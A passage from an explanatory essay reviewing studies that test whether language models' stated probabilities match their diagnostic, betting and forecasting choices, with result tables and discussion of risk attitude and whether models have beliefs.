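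Σ q_a(p) d_a

must never fall as p rises. The researcher does not know the values of d_a. A computer divides the stated probabilities into five groups and searches for the values, scaled from 0 to 1, that make the smallest step between neighbouring groups as large as possible. If that step is negative even for the best values, no utility function fits the choices.

### Four medical settings

Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The heart and diabetes cases came from patient records and a large US health survey, and the other two from probability models built by a pediatrician. Each setting had 200 cases, and the researchers repeated each question five times. The language model stated a probability in one conversation and, in another, diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred.

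The next table averages the results over the four settings. The second column shows how much the mean squared error in predicting the patient's true condition fell when the prediction used the action as well as the stated probability. The last column shows the smallest step from the second test.

| Model | Fall in prediction error | 95% interval | Smallest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% | 0.063 |
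| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | -4.8% to 15.1% | 0.112 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | -1.2% to 13.5% | 0.052 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% | 0.074 |

In the example above, if the model diagnoses half of the patients for whom it states 30%, and the disease rates in the two halves are 40% and 20%, knowing whether the model diagnosed a patient reduces the squared error by 4.8%. A 15% reduction would require rates of about 48% and 12%.

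Yamin and colleagues describe the discrepancies as small for the strongest models. That is fair on average, but not for heart disease, where the reduction was 10% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 18% with minimal reasoning and 22% for DeepSeek-R1. For diabetes it was below 1% for all three, but about 30% for Llama. In a separate statistical test, the actions contained some extra information in all 16 combinations of model and setting, but the improvement in prediction was clearly above zero in only eight.

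Part of the extra information in the diagnoses may come from noise in the stated probabilities. When a model answered the same medical question several times, its probabilities typically varied by about 10 points. A diagnosis from a separate conversation therefore acts as a second noisy measurement, and two such measurements predict the outcome better than one. Rounding the probabilities would have a similar effect. Averaging many stated probabilities for each patient before running the test would show how much of the discrepancy remains.

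A risk attitude that changes with the case can also make a model fail the first test. Suppose a model states 30% for everyone but diagnoses older patients more readily because it is more cautious about them. If older patients are ill more often, its diagnoses will carry information about who is ill that its stated probabilities don't. Yamin and colleagues count this information as part of the model's belief, because we can't tell from choices alone whether the model is more cautious about older patients or has a higher credence that they are ill.

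The models did better on the second test. Nine of the 16 combinations showed a clear shift in the right order, and six were consistent with no reversal. The only clear violation came from Llama on fever, where the smallest step was -0.011. Llama also had the largest positive step, 0.266, on infant crying, even though its actions reduced the prediction error by 11% there. A model's choices can thus follow its stated probability closely and still reflect information missing from that probability.

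### Why passing the tests does not establish a credence

Neither test provides a better probability when a stated one fails. The disease rates of 40% and 20% in the example describe the patients, and the model's credences may differ from them.

A stated probability can pass both tests and still differ from the model's credence. Suppose a model diagnoses a disease when its credence is above 40%, but always states half its credence. The halved numbers carry the same information and keep the patients in the same order, so the model passes. An observer who trusts the numbers will conclude that the model diagnoses above 20% and puts great weight on avoiding missed cases.

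Joint estimation could distinguish these two explanations by adding decisions with stated chances. The researcher replaces the patient's description with, for example, "30% of patients with this result have the disease" and varies the percentage. Suppose the model starts to make diagnoses at 40%. If it is then equally likely to diagnose a described patient or not, its credence that the patient has the disease should be about 40%, whatever probability it states. This inference again depends on the transfer assumption.

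One decision shows only whether the model's credence is above or below a threshold. To narrow it down, the researcher can vary how bad each kind of mistake is and measure the threshold for each version using stated probabilities. If a model screens a patient when its threshold is 20% but not when it is 33%, its credence lies between those values.

### Prizes that a model never receives

In all these methods, researchers ask a model to act as if dollars, points or patients were at stake. In the betting task, they even told the models in the prompt that no real money was involved.

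A critic could say that r describes only how a model completes questions about gambling. The model's training data includes textbook problems in which the right answer maximises expected value, and financial advice in which the right answer is to be careful. The fitted utility may then reflect which kind of text a question resembles rather than what the model values. The transfer assumption would also lose its justification, because a question about dice and one about an election may resemble different texts.

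Yamin and colleagues did not assume a particular utility function, partly because it is hard to justify assumptions about what a language model prefers and hard to give it a credible incentive. Studies of people can at least assume that subjects prefer more money to less. In a further experiment, they told the models that their answers would be scored by squared error, as under the quadratic scoring rule. The probabilities stated by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed by about as much as they normally varied between repetitions. These models may already have been giving their best estimates, or the imaginary score may not have affected them. Llama's probabilities moved by about 22 points, more than twice their usual variation, but the prompt's wording also changed, which could explain the shift.

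### Judging the parameters by new choices

An analyst can accept much of this objection and still use the parameters. If r, λ and π predict choices left out of the fit, they are useful whether or not the model wants money.

The $100 ticket valued at $40 illustrates such a test. An agent with a credence of 0.63 and r = 0.5 and one with a credence of 0.40 and r = 0 would both value it at $40, and raising the prize would not distinguish them. But the first agent would refuse to swap the ticket for a 50% roulette chance of $100, while the second would accept. A ticket that pays $100 if E happens and $50 otherwise would also separate them, since it is worth about $80 to the first and $70 to the second. If the lotteries give r = 0.5 and the model then behaves like the first agent, the corrected credence has correctly predicted choices that the raw valuation would have got wrong.

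A researcher could run a similar test on Pal and colleagues' data by inferring a model's credence from its bet at one market price and using that credence to predict its bet at another.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) provides the best evidence so far that one number can predict many of a model's choices. Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, on screening patients for kidney disease, identifying werewolves in a social deduction game and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each of 500 cases per domain, a model answered 16 questions in separate conversations, three about probability and 13 that required a decision.

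Their statistical model gives each case a single number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the degree of belief. The chance of a "yes" to decision j is

logit P(yes) = α_j + β_j logit(z)

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1-p)), α_j sets the threshold for that decision and β_j sets how sharply the answers change around it. To test the model, Smolin and Wilder inferred z for new cases from the probability questions and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse.

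For the most capable language models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time. Replacing z with two numbers per case did not improve the predictions. They also remained accurate when the researchers fitted the model to two domains and two ways of describing the decision, then tested it on a third domain and a third description. Predictions for weaker language models were considerably less accurate. These results are more encouraging than those from the betting task, but the language models are mostly newer and no market price was involved.

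### From prediction to belief

Smolin and Wilder gave models a probability threshold in some decisions and described an equivalent bet in others. For instance, a risk-neutral agent should accept a bet that wins 2 points or loses 1 if the probability of winning is above 33%. Weaker models often needed a higher z to accept the bet than to act under the threshold. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain this.

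Their data can't confirm it, because the scale of z comes from the models' stated probabilities. Suppose a model accepts the 2-to-1 bet only when z is above 45%. It may be risk averse, or it may act on a credence of 33% when it states 45%. If the threshold can vary freely for each question, both explanations predict the same answers to all 16 questions. Offering the same bet on a random draw with known odds would help to separate them. If the model still accepts only above 45%, the likely cause is its attitude to the bet. If it accepts at 33%, the cause is its credence or an aversion to unknown odds.

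The strongest models showed little difference between the bets and the equivalent thresholds, so correcting for risk would change little for them in bets over a few points. A single stated probability also gave more than 90% of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder obtained from all the other answers. Asking such a model directly for a probability may therefore be nearly as informative as a long series of bets.

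Whether this counts as belief depends on one's view of belief. Philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman describe a view called interpretationism, on which a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as rational predicts its actions well enough. On that view, successfully predicting a model's new choices is direct evidence that it has beliefs. Smolin and Wilder grant that someone who thinks belief requires a particular internal state, or an understanding of what is at stake, could accept every prediction and still deny that the model believes anything.

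The predictions also do not show how the model produces its answers. The prompts required reasoning before each answer, so a model could have written a probability and applied the stated threshold to it. In that case, the results would show that it reaches similar probabilities each time, but not that it has a credence before it starts reasoning. In a further experiment with two of the models, the reasoning text accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities stated for the same case. A credence estimated from many separate conversations is therefore an average, and the credence behind any one decision may be quite different.

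Parameters that predict new hypothetical bets may not apply to choices that have real effects. A researcher could test this by fitting the parameters to hypothetical choices and then using them to predict how a software agent spends an actual budget.
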